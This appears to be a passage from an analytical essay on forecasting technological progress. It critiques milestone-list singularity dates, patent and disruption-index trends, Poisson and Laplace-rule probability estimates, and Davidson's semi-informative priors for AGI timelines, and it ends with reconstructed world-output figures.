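| Grinchenko | Turning points in evolution | 1981 | Slower change afterwards |
| Modis | Turning points since the Big Bang | About 2000 | Slower change afterwards |
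| Panov | His own 20 milestones | 2004 | He went on to study the slowdown of technology |
| Korotayev | Panov's list | 2027 | Slower change in the long term |
| Korotayev | Modis's list | 2029 | Slower change in the long term |
| Kurzweil | Modis's list, among others | 2045 | Extremely fast progress |

Compilers have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one milestone. One entry in Modis's list covers little besides the first orangutan. The entry for 1900 covers modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane, and the entry for 1950 covers the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik.

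Grouping matters because Modis assumed that all milestones are equally important and calculated the complexity each one added by dividing its importance by the time until the next, so only the gaps between milestones affect the result. Adding the microprocessor (1971) would have split the 45-year gap after 1950 into gaps of 21 and 24 years. This would have more than doubled the complexity assigned to the 1950 entry, although nothing about DNA or Sputnik would have changed.

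### How a list can create acceleration

Gaps can shrink towards the present even if events happen at a constant rate. Suppose that λ important events happen every year, and that the chance of finding an event on the list is c ÷ a, where a is its age in years and c is a constant. (The formula applies only to ages above c, since a chance can't exceed 100%.) The list then contains λc ÷ a events per year at age a. The number between ages a and 2a is

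∫ (λc ÷ s) ds, from s = a to s = 2a, which equals λc × ln 2

The expression no longer contains the age a, so every doubling of age contributes the same number of entries. The table shows the result for one event a year and c = 10.

| Age of events, years | Events that happened | Average chance of being on the list | Events on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 10 | 69% | 6.9 |
| 20–40 | 20 | 35% | 6.9 |
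| 40–80 | 40 | 17% | 6.9 |
| 1,280–2,560 | 1,280 | 0.5% | 6.9 |

An event's age is the year of compilation minus the year of the event, so the rate on the list can also be written as

events listed per year = λc ÷ (year of compilation − year of event)

This has the same form as Korotayev's hyperbola. On log-log axes it is a straight line with a slope of −1, and it goes to infinity in the year someone compiled the list. A forecaster who took the list at face value would predict an imminent singularity no matter when the list was compiled.

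The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested the idea behind this calculation. His *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* first presents his own list of major developments, in which the intervals halve each time and converge on about 2040. He then warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see that date. He suggests that people and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length the further back they go, so that the period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much space as the one from four to eight.

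He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back at recent milestones. Printing with movable type reached the West around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, they would shrink to zero around 1540.

Schmidhuber also mentions a faster kind of forgetting, in which all events older than n years share an amount of memory proportional to 1 ÷ n. If events occurred at a constant rate, the number listed per year would then fall as the inverse square of their age. Korotayev estimated the power from the data and found 1.003 for Modis's list and 1.01 for Panov's, which match the first kind of forgetting and not the second.

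Real acceleration would fit those powers equally well. If the true rate of events falls with age as 1 ÷ a^p, and the chance of being listed falls as 1 ÷ a^q, we can estimate only the sum p + q from the list, not how much of the acceleration is real. A sum of one could mean that development really accelerated and the historians were unbiased, that events came at a constant rate and the historians forgot most of the old ones, or anything in between. Something in between seems most likely to me, and it would be strange if a few million people with stone tools had invented as much per century as the modern world.

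The near-perfect fit is weaker evidence than it looks. In Modis's list, the gap after each milestone is always between a third and nine-tenths of that milestone's age, while the ages run from 50 to 10 billion years. Over that range, a straight line on log-log axes explains almost all the variation even if individual gaps are off by a factor of two. The agreement between the two lists doesn't rule out forgetting either. Panov and Modis used different sources but worked within a few years of each other, so the same kind of forgetting would give them similar curves and dates.

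The singularity date also depends heavily on the last entry. Fitting the hyperbola to Modis's list with the power fixed at one gives 2027, close to Korotayev's 2029. Leaving out only the final entry (the Internet and the human genome) gives 2003, about when Modis compiled the list. The older entries fit both dates about equally well, because a difference of 24 years is tiny compared with the thousands of years since those events.

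### Inventions that nobody has recognised yet

Lists can also make progress appear to slow down. People can take decades to recognize that an invention was important, so a list may omit many events from the years just before its publication. Buera and colleagues stop at 1999 for this reason. Suppose 40 important events happen every year, and a chronology includes 90% of those from 50 years ago but only half of those from the last decade. The count would fall from 36 a year to 20, even though important events were just as frequent.

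Huebner used events up to 2003 from a book published in 2004. His curve falls from 41 events a year in 1980 to 36 in 2000. That fall could disappear if the book omitted one in eight of the important events around 2000 that later historians would include. Delayed recognition is a much less convincing explanation for the fall in events per person. To keep the rate at 16 a year per billion people, the world would have needed about 98 events in 2000, so the book would have had to omit nearly two-thirds of them.

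Forgetting makes the count rise towards the present, while delayed recognition holds it down in the last few decades. Together, they can make events that happened at a constant rate appear to accelerate for thousands of years and then level off just before the list ends, much like the turning point that Modis found.

About twenty years after his original paper, Modis reported in an update that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one at around 2033. The missing milestones count against the exponential curve, but Modis was judging events that were at most about 14 years old, and he decided what qualified himself. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) then added AI as a milestone comparable in importance to the Internet. On that list, the next milestone is due around 2050–2052.

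### Comparing lists from different dates

Lists compiled in different years could help separate real acceleration from forgetting. A researcher could take general histories of technology published in years such as 1900, 1950 and 2000, choose milestones from each by the same rule, and fit a hyperbola to each set. The singularity should fall about a century later for the last book than for the first if the acceleration comes from forgetting, and at roughly the same date if the acceleration is real.

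The same books would allow a more direct check using events from a fixed period, such as 1850–1875. Those events were 25 to 50 years old in 1900 and 125 to 150 years old in 2000. If the chance of being listed falls as 1 ÷ a, the later book should contain about a quarter as many of them as the earlier book. If delayed recognition matters more, the later book should contain more of them. Unless the books are similar in length and scope, the researcher would have to compare shares of all entries instead of numbers. Wikipedia keeps its past versions, so someone could also repeat the count by Buera and colleagues on the 2010 version and see how many innovations from the 1990s editors have added since.

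Modis's papers allow a rough version of this test. In 2002 he concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum. His 2025 paper puts the maximum "around our times". *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) suggests that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. His estimated turning point has stayed close to the present for more than twenty years, as it would if it came from the way people compile lists. But a broad peak could also last that long, and he changed the list in the meantime.

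Meyer's four dates fit the forgetting explanation less well. He published them in 1947, so forgetting alone should make them converge around that year, but they converge more than two centuries later. Four dates are too few to determine whether forgetting explains the pattern, especially since the most recent was almost 200 years old when he used it.

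## Are patents a better count of inventions?

A patent is a government grant of the right to stop others from making or using an invention for a set number of years. Patent offices record an invention within a few years of its appearance, so the record does not depend on whether historians later remember it. Each patent gives dates, names the inventors, cites earlier patents and describes the invention. An examiner follows an official procedure to decide whether the invention is new and useful, rather than relying on taste as a compiler like Modis does. The US office granted about 3.7 million patents between 1980 and 2010, while Modis's combined list has 27 milestones.

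However, the standard for a patent is not very high. Griliches reports that about two in three US applications succeed, that most patents are worth very little and that a small number account for most of the value. A raw count gives minor improvements the same weight as major inventions such as the transistor.

### Examiners, courts and secrecy

Griliches (1989) argues in *Patents* that US patent grants fell during the 1970s because the Patent Office's budgets were tight. He calculated how many patents the office would have granted if it had always approved 65% of applications and taken the same time to process them. That number is almost flat through the 1970s, because applications barely fell. Actual grants followed the number of examiners, and 1% more examiners went with about 1% more patents. Grants dipped sharply in 1979, when the office had no money to print patents it had already approved.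 That April, Senator Birch Bayh complained in his *Letter from Birch Bayh to Ernest F. Hollings, 4 12 1979* that the office could not replace examiners who left.

Counting applications avoids this problem, but their number depends on whether firms think a patent is worth having. US inventors' applications grew about as fast as the economy in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and peaked in the late 1920s. They were roughly flat from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, while research spending grew. Griliches discusses several possible reasons. Courts became more hostile to corporate patents in the late 1930s, some industries came to rely on secrecy or on being first to market, and higher wages made the paperwork more expensive. A shift of research towards industries that patent less, such as computing, had only a small effect.

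He estimated that the number of applications for a given amount of research fell by about 1 to 2% a year. If firms stopped patenting their least valuable inventions, the count could stay flat while invention increased. There is some support for this in data on renewal fees, which owners pay only if a patent is still worth something. A study of these fees in three European countries suggests that the average patent became more valuable between 1955 and 1975.

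Some innovative firms have few or no patents. *Beyond Patents*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, found that only 41% of 170 start-ups valued at $1 billion or more in early 2018 had a patent.

Observers have often mistaken slow growth in patents for slow progress. In 1935 the sociologist Robert Merton noted that US patents had barely kept pace with population since 1885, and suspected that technological advance was slowing. A 1952 paper discussed whether the rate of invention was declining. Huebner's use of patents per head is a later example.

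### Many more patents, no faster growth

From the 1950s to the late 1980s, patents seemed to track productivity well. Griliches plotted total factor productivity against a running total of US patent applications that gave less weight to applications as they aged, and the two lines were closely parallel.

Issues in Science and Technology reports that US patent grants rose almost sixfold between 1984 and 2015, while productivity growth was no higher on average than before 1984. The sixfold figure looks too high. Griliches gives about 62,000 grants for 1980, and the average for 2011–2016 was about 277,000 a year, based on data from a later study, or 4.5 times as many.

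If patents had kept their value, even a 4.5-fold increase should have noticeably raised productivity growth. Griliches estimated that patented inventions account for at most a quarter of that growth, or up to half a percentage point a year. With 4.5 times as many patents, each as useful as before, their contribution could have risen by as much as 1.75 points, nearly doubling productivity growth. Either the average patent now adds much less, or a larger economy needs more inventions to grow at the same rate, as Bloom and colleagues' findings on research suggest. In either case, a forecaster who extended the parallel lines in 1990 would have been wrong.

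### Breakthrough patents

Weighting patents by importance could make the count more useful. A simple weight is the number of later patents that cite each one. Griliches describes a study of CT scanners by Manuel Trajtenberg, in which the raw count of patents followed firms' research spending, while the citation-weighted count followed the benefits to users more closely.

Kelly, Papanikolaou, Seru and Taddy (2021), in *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, used the text of patents instead. US patents have routinely listed citations only since 1947, but their text goes back to the nineteenth century. The method compares the words in each patent with those in earlier and later ones, giving more weight to words that were rare when the patent appeared. The score is

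importance = similarity to later patents ÷ similarity to earlier patents

Suppose a patent for an early telephone has a similarity of 0.05 to earlier patents and 0.20 to later ones. Its score is 4. A patent for a slightly better plough, with a similarity of 0.20 to both, scores 1. Kelly and colleagues call the highest-scoring patents breakthroughs and found three main waves of them: electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications since the 1980s.

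These waves match the usual history of technology. That is reassuring, but it is only partly independent evidence, because the researchers also checked their scores against patents already known as landmarks. The method also needs years of later patents to score a new one, so it is little help in spotting a wave that has just begun.

### The disruption index

Another measure suggests that recent patents are less important than earlier ones. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Park, Leahey and Funk used the CD index, which measures whether an invention replaces earlier work or builds on it. As Curry and Waltman explain in *Disruption eruption* (2026), an invention seems to have broken away from earlier work if later patents cite it without citing the patents it built on, and seems to have added to that work if they cite both.

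The calculation covers patents from the five years after the invention. Let F be the number that cite only the new patent, B the number that cite both it and at least one of its predecessors, and R the number that cite only the predecessors. Then

CD index = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The index runs from −1, when every later patent cites both the new patent and its predecessors, to 1, when they all cite only the new one. The first column of figures shows a patent that mostly builds on earlier work. The second shows the same patent in a database that is missing the patent's references to its predecessors.

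| Later patents | Complete record | References missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cite only the new patent (F) | 2 | 7 |
| Cite both (B) | 5 | 0 |
| Cite only its predecessors (R) | 3 | 0 |
| CD index | −0.3 | 1 |

The five patents that cite both the new patent and its predecessors now seem to cite only the new one, and the three that cite only the predecessors are no longer counted. The new patent therefore gets the highest possible score for disruption, even though it built on earlier work.

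Park, Leahey and Funk calculated that the average index for US patents fell from 0.39 in 1980 to 0.05 in 2010. They found a similar decline in scientific papers from 1945 and attributed it partly to researchers relying on a narrower range of existing knowledge.

### Citations from before 1976

*Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2026) attributes most of the decline in disruptive patents to missing references. The original analysis left out all citations to patents published before 1976. A 1980 patent cites 13 patents, all from 1958 to 1974, so the analysis treated it as having no predecessors. A 2003 patent kept all 11 of its references.

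Restoring the old citations lowers the 1980 average from 0.39 to 0.09 and leaves the 2010 average at 0.05, so the missing citations account for 88% of the decline. Macher and colleagues also removed citations from before 1986, and then from before 1996, and got a similar steep fall after each cut. This is strong evidence that removing old citations produces the fall. The distortion was largest in mechanical engineering, where patents cite older work, and smallest in information technology.

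Under a 1999 act, the US patent office began to publish applications 18 months after filing, and inventors began to cite these applications as well as granted patents. By 2015, a quarter of all citations were to applications, so an analysis that leaves them out makes recent patents look more disruptive than they are. With both corrections, the average falls slightly until 2005 and is then roughly stable until 2016.

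The remaining decline, from 0.09 to 0.05, is a fall of more than 40%, but Macher and colleagues call it marginal because it covers only 2% of the index's possible range. They also find that the number of patents with an index above 0.75 more than doubled between 1980 and 2016. These patents' share of all patents could still have fallen, since the total grew about 4.5-fold. For forecasting how many major inventions the world gets, the number of high-index patents is more relevant than the average index.

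Part of the remaining decline may come from longer reference lists. Macher and colleagues' totals imply that the average patent cited about 12 earlier patents in 1980–2010 and about 19 in 2011–2016. Longer lists tend to increase R, which pulls the index towards zero. For example, a patent with F = 5, B = 2 and R = 3 scores 0.3. If another ten later patents cite one of its predecessors but not the patent itself, the same invention scores 0.15.

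### Works with no references

Holst and co-authors made a related criticism in 2024. A paper or patent with no recorded references gets an index of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must be zero. If older records are more likely to lack references, the average will fall as record-keeping improves. Holst's team checked 100 papers that their database listed as having no references, and 93 did have some.

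Park, Leahey and Funk replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (March 2025) that this showed a fault in their critics' database. Their own source of papers included 48 of the 100 and had references for 45 of them. They also argued that some works with no references really are disruptive, including several founding patents in biotechnology. In a database, however, a pioneering patent with no predecessors looks the same as an ordinary one whose references are missing.

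In the main part of their reply, Park and colleagues applied their critics' own adjustment for works with no references and still found a fall of 0.082 for papers from 1945 to 2010 and 0.155 for patents from 1980 to 2010. To show that the fall for patents is large, they compared it with the gap between the average patent (0.123) and 37 landmark patents identified by Kelly and colleagues (0.270).

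This is a good answer to Holst and co-authors but not to Macher and colleagues, because the patent estimate uses the original data, which leave out citations to patents from before 1976. A 1980 patent that lost 11 of its 12 references still counts as having references, so the adjustment does not correct its inflated index.

Both sides also compared the real citations with a network in which a computer had shuffled which works cite which. Park and colleagues dropped R from the index for this comparison because the shuffling mostly preserves it. Without R, the average index fell in the real network and stayed flat in the shuffled one. But almost every work in the shuffled network scores close to 1, whether or not it has references. A change in the share of works without references would barely change the shuffled network's average, so the flat average doesn't rule out missing references as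 the cause of the decline in the real network.

The evidence for a decline is stronger for papers. Even excluding papers with no references, the average paper fell 15.5 percentile points in the disruptiveness ranking between 1945 and 2010. One possible explanation comes from a study of 12.5 million scientists, reported in Hindustan Times' *Why science is becoming less innovative*, which found that scientists become less likely to produce disruptive work as they age.

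*Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) reviews some of the proposed variants of the index. One leaves out R, and another multiplies the index by the number of citations, which can make a heavily cited patent look extremely disruptive even if its index is close to zero. Changing the formula does not restore missing citations, and Macher and colleagues found the same upward bias in the variants they tested. In *Meta Morsels 3* (October 2026), Curry described the dispute as not yet fully resolved, with a possible compromise emerging.

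### Forecasting from a changing archive

Missing records at the start of a series can change a forecast by decades. The table extrapolates the average index for patents from its values in 1980 and 2010.

| Citations to patents from before 1976 | 1980 | 2010 | A straight line reaches zero in | Halving time at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.39 | 0.05 | 2014 | 10 years |
| Included | 0.09 | 0.05 | 2047 | 35 years |

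Gaps in coverage can also distort comparisons between countries. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) finds that US inventors' patents seem less disruptive than those from leading countries in Europe and East Asia. Inventors and examiners tend to cite patents from their own country, so a single patent office's records miss more of the citations involving foreign inventions.

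More data do not solve this problem, since the same gap can affect every one of several million patents. A forecaster can test for it, as Macher and colleagues did, by removing the records before a later date and checking whether the same trend appears after that date. It also helps to find out how long a gap's effect lasts. Park, Leahey and Funk started their series four years after the 1976 cut, but the original and corrected averages came close together only around 2000. From about 2005, the missing citations to applications raised the original average, so only about five years of the 30-year series were largely free of both distortions.

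## How does a count of past events become a probability?

Counts of milestones and patents show whether inventions are becoming more common, but forecasters often need the probability that a particular kind of event will happen by a given date. The simplest way to calculate it is with the Poisson model, which assumes that events happen at random at a constant average rate and that one event doesn't affect the chance of another.

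Suppose a river has flooded a village five times in 100 years. Ten years should then bring half a flood on average. To turn this into a probability, divide the ten years into n short periods, each with a chance of 0.5 ÷ n of a flood. The chance that all of them pass without one is (1 − 0.5 ÷ n)^n, which approaches exp(−0.5), or 61%, as the periods get shorter. That leaves a 39% chance of at least one flood. In general, if k events happened in T years,

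chance of at least one event in the next h years = 1 − exp(−k × h ÷ T)

### General-purpose technologies

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving and makes many further inventions possible. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 of them in their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, which they placed in the twenty-first century. Seven are from the twentieth century: the motor vehicle, the aeroplane, mass production, the computer, lean production, the Internet and biotechnology.

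The table applies the Poisson formula to four stretches of this list.

| Window | Technologies | Expected number in 20 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10,000 years | 24 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 1400–2000 | 15 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 1750–1900 | 6 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Twentieth century | 7 | 1.4 | 75% |

Small sample sizes explain little of the difference. If the twentieth-century count differs from its underlying rate only by chance, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 2.8 to 14.4 technologies per century, which implies a 43% to 94% chance of a new one within 20 years. The same calculation for the full list gives 3% to 7%.

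The window matters so much because the recorded rate was not constant. At the average rate for the last 10,000 years, a century should bring 0.24 new technologies, and the chance of seven or more is below one in a hundred million. Either the rate rose or the compilers left out more of the older technologies, a bias that affects all such lists. Either way, the 10,000-year average is a poor estimate of the present rate.

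A weakness of the short window is that a few judgements can change the count. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list the motor vehicle separately from the internal combustion engine, and they include lean production, which is a way of organising factories. Someone who merged the motor vehicle with the engine and dropped lean production would count five technologies and get a probability of 63%.

### Do innovations come in waves?

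A forecaster can avoid choosing a window by using the whole record and letting the rate change over time. Poisson regression does this by fitting a curve to the logarithm of the rate. Economists have used it on counts of basic innovations (radical new products and processes) to test the theory that economies move in "long waves" of about 50 years.

Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that firms neglect radical inventions while existing products are profitable and turn to them in depressions. If so, basic innovations should arrive in clusters. But random events also cluster, so the test is whether innovations cluster more than chance would produce. In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. A variance above the mean, called overdispersion, suggests clustering, although a rising trend can also cause it.

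Silverberg (2003) reviews this research in *Long Waves* and criticizes much of it. Some researchers divided their data into periods based on the supposed dates of the waves, a method that can pick out years that were busy or quiet by chance. In earlier work, Silverberg and Lehnert found that the rate of basic innovations rose by 0.5% to 1% a year, doubling every 70 to 140 years. After they removed this trend, the overdispersion was much smaller but still significant.

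In *Breaking the waves*, Silverberg and Verspagen (2003) combined several earlier lists, counting each innovation once and using its earliest date. They compared the Poisson model with a negative binomial model, in which the rate also fluctuates at random. The negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted better, so the clusters are real. But the clusters did not recur at regular intervals, and a busy period did not make another one more likely. Silverberg and Verspagen concluded that economists who attribute long waves to clusters of innovations had claimed more than the evidence supports.

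By contrast, De Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, fitted regular cycles to yearly counts for 1764–1976 and found five, with lengths of 5, 13, 24, 34 and 61 years. But a 61-year cycle can repeat only three and a half times in that period, and Silverberg warns that noise in a short series can produce apparent cycles that do not appear in other data. These cycles are not a reliable basis for dating the next major innovation unless they also predict counts from after 1976.

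The trend raises the forecast probability, and clustering lowers it. If general-purpose technologies followed the same trend as basic innovations and seven appeared in the twentieth century, the chance of another within 20 years of 2000 would be 85% to 91%, instead of 75% with a constant rate and no clustering. If the rate is constant but the technologies cluster enough to make the variance of their count twice the mean, the chance falls to 62%, because technologies that arrive together leave longer gaps between clusters.

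Neither growth rate can have held for all of history. Projecting the twentieth-century count backward at even 0.5% a year gives practically no general-purpose technologies before the year 1, but the list has seven, including the wheel and writing.

An innovation may also affect the economy long after it appears, so the two dates need separate forecasts. Silverberg and Lehnert found almost no correlation between innovation and productivity growth in the same years, but innovation was an excellent predictor of productivity growth 20 to 30 years later.

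### Sudden jumps in technological trends

Experts choose which basic innovations to list by judging their importance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) instead looked for sudden jumps in measured trends, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. It measured each jump by how many years ahead of the trend it was. In its example, a record has been rising by two units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new technology reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years.

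The researchers examined 38 trends and found that 63 events had produced 88 jumps of at least ten years. Ten of those events caused jumps that were both "large" (at least 100 years) and "robust" (the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out). The ten events include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and nuclear weapons.

The trends are far from a random sample. The researchers started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, some of them suggested by members of the public, and then looked for data on them. They therefore treat the frequency of jumps in this sample as a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends.

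*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that large, robust jumps happen at an average rate of about 0.1% a year for each trend. Under the Poisson formula, that gives a trend a 2% chance of at least one such jump in 20 years. But these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend, so they are fairly common per unit of progress even though they are rare per year. A forecaster who expects a technology to improve much faster than in the past should therefore expect a higher chance of a jump each year.

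Most of the jumps happened after 1800, possibly because older data are scarce, and Grace found no obvious rise in their rate since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960. Chance could explain this apparent slowdown, because even at a constant rate, at least seven of nine events would fall in the first half of a 120-year period about 9% of the time.

The size of a jump depends on the curve the forecaster expected. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of Royal Navy ships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic curve, which fitted the naval data better.

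The count also depends on the measure. The 1858 telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a message of 98 words. The cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but a ship was still faster for messages over about 1,400 words.

Two of Grace's observations are also evidence against the Poisson formula's assumption that jumps are independent random events. Fifteen trends changed growth rate sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of faster progress to come. Some jumps were also predictable. A ballistic missile must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so anyone tracking rocket speeds before 1957 could have foreseen that the first to cross it would be far faster than any aircraft.

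### Laplace's rule for an event that has never happened

If an event has never happened, k is zero and the Poisson formula gives it no chance of ever happening. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace dealt with a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

Laplace assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before the first trial every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, high values of p have become less plausible, in proportion to (1 − p)^n. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p with these weights:

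∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp, from p = 0 to p = 1, which equals 1 ÷ (n + 2)

The result is the same as if someone had seen one success and one failure before the real trials began. To cover the next m trials, multiply their chances of failure together. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Suppose researchers have tried to build a machine for 70 years without success. If each year is a trial, the chance that they succeed in the next ten years is 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. Now suppose the field has grown so fast that those ten years will contain as much research as the previous 70. If a trial is instead a fixed amount of research, and the past research still counts as 70 trials, the next ten years also count as 70. The chance is then 70 ÷ 141, or about 50%.

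A comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* reaches a similar result for AI by a different argument. If the number of people interested in when AI will arrive grows exponentially, about half of the people who ask before it arrives will ask during the last doubling. Someone asking today should therefore expect AI within roughly one doubling. This assumes that the growth continues until AI arrives and that someone asking today is a random member of the whole group. The first assumption is doubtful because interest in AI could level off or fall long before then.

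### Davidson's modified rule

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) applied a modified version of Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI.

AI research began as a field in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. Laplace's rule, with each year counted as one trial, gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The ten-year figure also changes with the length of a trial, to 83% for two-year trials and 99% for monthly ones.

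He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower chance of success on the first trial, 1 ÷ N. In the version he uses most, the formula becomes

chance of at least one success in the next m trials = m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value for N is 300, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. In the machine example, N = 300 lowers the chance for the next ten years from 12% to 2.6%. If those ten years contain as much research as the previous 70, N = 300 lowers the chance from 50% to 16%.

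The result depends most on the choice of N, which Davidson bases on several comparisons. He lists 11 ambitious goals that fields of science and engineering have achieved, with a median time of 75 years, and adjusts for successes being easier to remember than failures. A notable open conjecture in mathematics has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Technologies that transform work and society have appeared perhaps twice in history, which suggests a chance below 1 in 130. Davidson considers all these arguments fairly weak and prefers an N between 100 and 1,000. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000.

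When N is large, past failure is weak evidence. If N is 300, 64 years without success reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A very low forecast therefore has to come mainly from a belief, held before counting those years, that AGI was likely to take centuries.

### Years, researchers or computing power

A trial in the rule can be something other than a year. With Laplace's original 50% chance of success on the first trial, counting each researcher's year of work as a trial raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%, because the field was growing so fast that researchers would do about two and a half times as much work in the years to 2036 as in all the years before. If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the total research done so far, the chance is 14%.

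Davidson prefers the percentage version because ideas may get harder to find. In the economic model he uses, the level of technology A rises each year by δ × L × A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. Over time, A becomes roughly proportional to R^(1 ÷ (1 − φ)), where R is the total number of researcher-years. Each 1% increase in R then raises A by a fixed percentage. Davidson assumes that each of these increases in A has the same chance of producing AGI.

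He sets that chance so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, like American research as a whole, gets the same forecast as it would if each trial were a calendar year. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year, so AI gets around two and a half times as many trials per year as a typical field. For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest training compute used so far.

| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Low | Central | High |
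|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The compute forecast depends on how much the most expensive training run by 2036 costs. With N = 300 in calendar years and one doubling of research counted as equal to five doublings of compute, the chance is 7% if that run costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion. The central figure of 15% also gives half the weight to starting the count around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable.

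Davidson combined the three clocks with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible and got an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. He set the weights by intuition, and other choices he finds plausible give results from 1% to 18%.

### Objections to the prior and the start date

A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the method, objects that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. According to Davidson's report, nobody has to believe in literal trials, because the formula can be treated as a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might take. Choosing N = 300 then means giving even odds that AGI takes less than about 300 years of effort. This makes N easier to understand, but its value is still a guess.

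Another objection is that the chance of success cannot be constant if AGI requires several steps in order. Davidson tested models with such steps, which gave much lower chances in the early years but came within a factor of two of his original estimates after a few decades. But these models assumed no knowledge of how many steps remained, so someone with good evidence on that could get a very different answer.

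Davidson also accepts that the method ignores how capable AI systems already are. He thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems of the time were far from AGI. It can also make them too low, because when each calendar year is one trial, a year with a major advance but no AGI counts as a failure, the same as a year with no advance.

One objection to starting the count in 1956 is that people have always tried to automate their work, so it should begin in 5000 BCE. With N = 100, the earlier start lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. Davidson replies that an ancient year should count for less than a modern one, because technology advanced more slowly then. He weights each year by world population, by growth in gross world product or by growth in French output per person. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 modern years,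 respectively, and the chance rises to 4% to 5%.

For the list of general-purpose technologies, the same weights remove most of the disagreement between estimates from different time windows. Twenty of the technologies date from between 5000 BCE and 2000 CE. Weighting by economic growth makes the years before 1956 count as 220 modern years, so those twenty appeared over the equivalent of 264 modern years. The chance of another within 20 years is then 78%, close to the 75% from the twentieth century alone. The other two sets of weights give 85% and 89%. This agreement depends on assuming that new technologies arrive in proportion to growth or population, and on historians' reconstructions of figures for ancient economies.

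## What can ten thousand years of economic data predict?

Forecasters can also extrapolate directly from the reconstructed figures that Davidson used to weight ancient years. World output has grown at an increasing rate for most of the last ten thousand years, and some curves fitted to it go to infinity within a few decades of the present. The credibility of these curves depends on how much of the record is based on evidence and whether the cause of the acceleration still operates.

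### Where the figures come from

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated gross world product (GWP) for the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820, 1870 and 1913, and for more recent dates. Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended these estimates back to 10,000 BCE by multiplying population by income per person. His early population figures come mainly from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Such estimates draw on a few ancient censuses, such as those of China and Rome, and on how many people a given type of farming can feed. He assumed that income per person in 10,000 BCE was $400 a year in 1990 prices, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. The last column of the table is calculated from his series.

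| Year | Population, millions | Output per person, 1990 dollars | GWP, billions of 1990 dollars | Yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 | – |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 | 0.04% |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 | 0.04% |
| 1500 | 438 | 625 | 274 | 0.17% |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 | 0.31% |
| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 | 1.4% |
| 1950 | 2,528 | 2,104 | 5,318 | 1.8% |
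| 1973 | 3,923 | 4,081 | 16,009 | 4.9% |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 | 3.4% |

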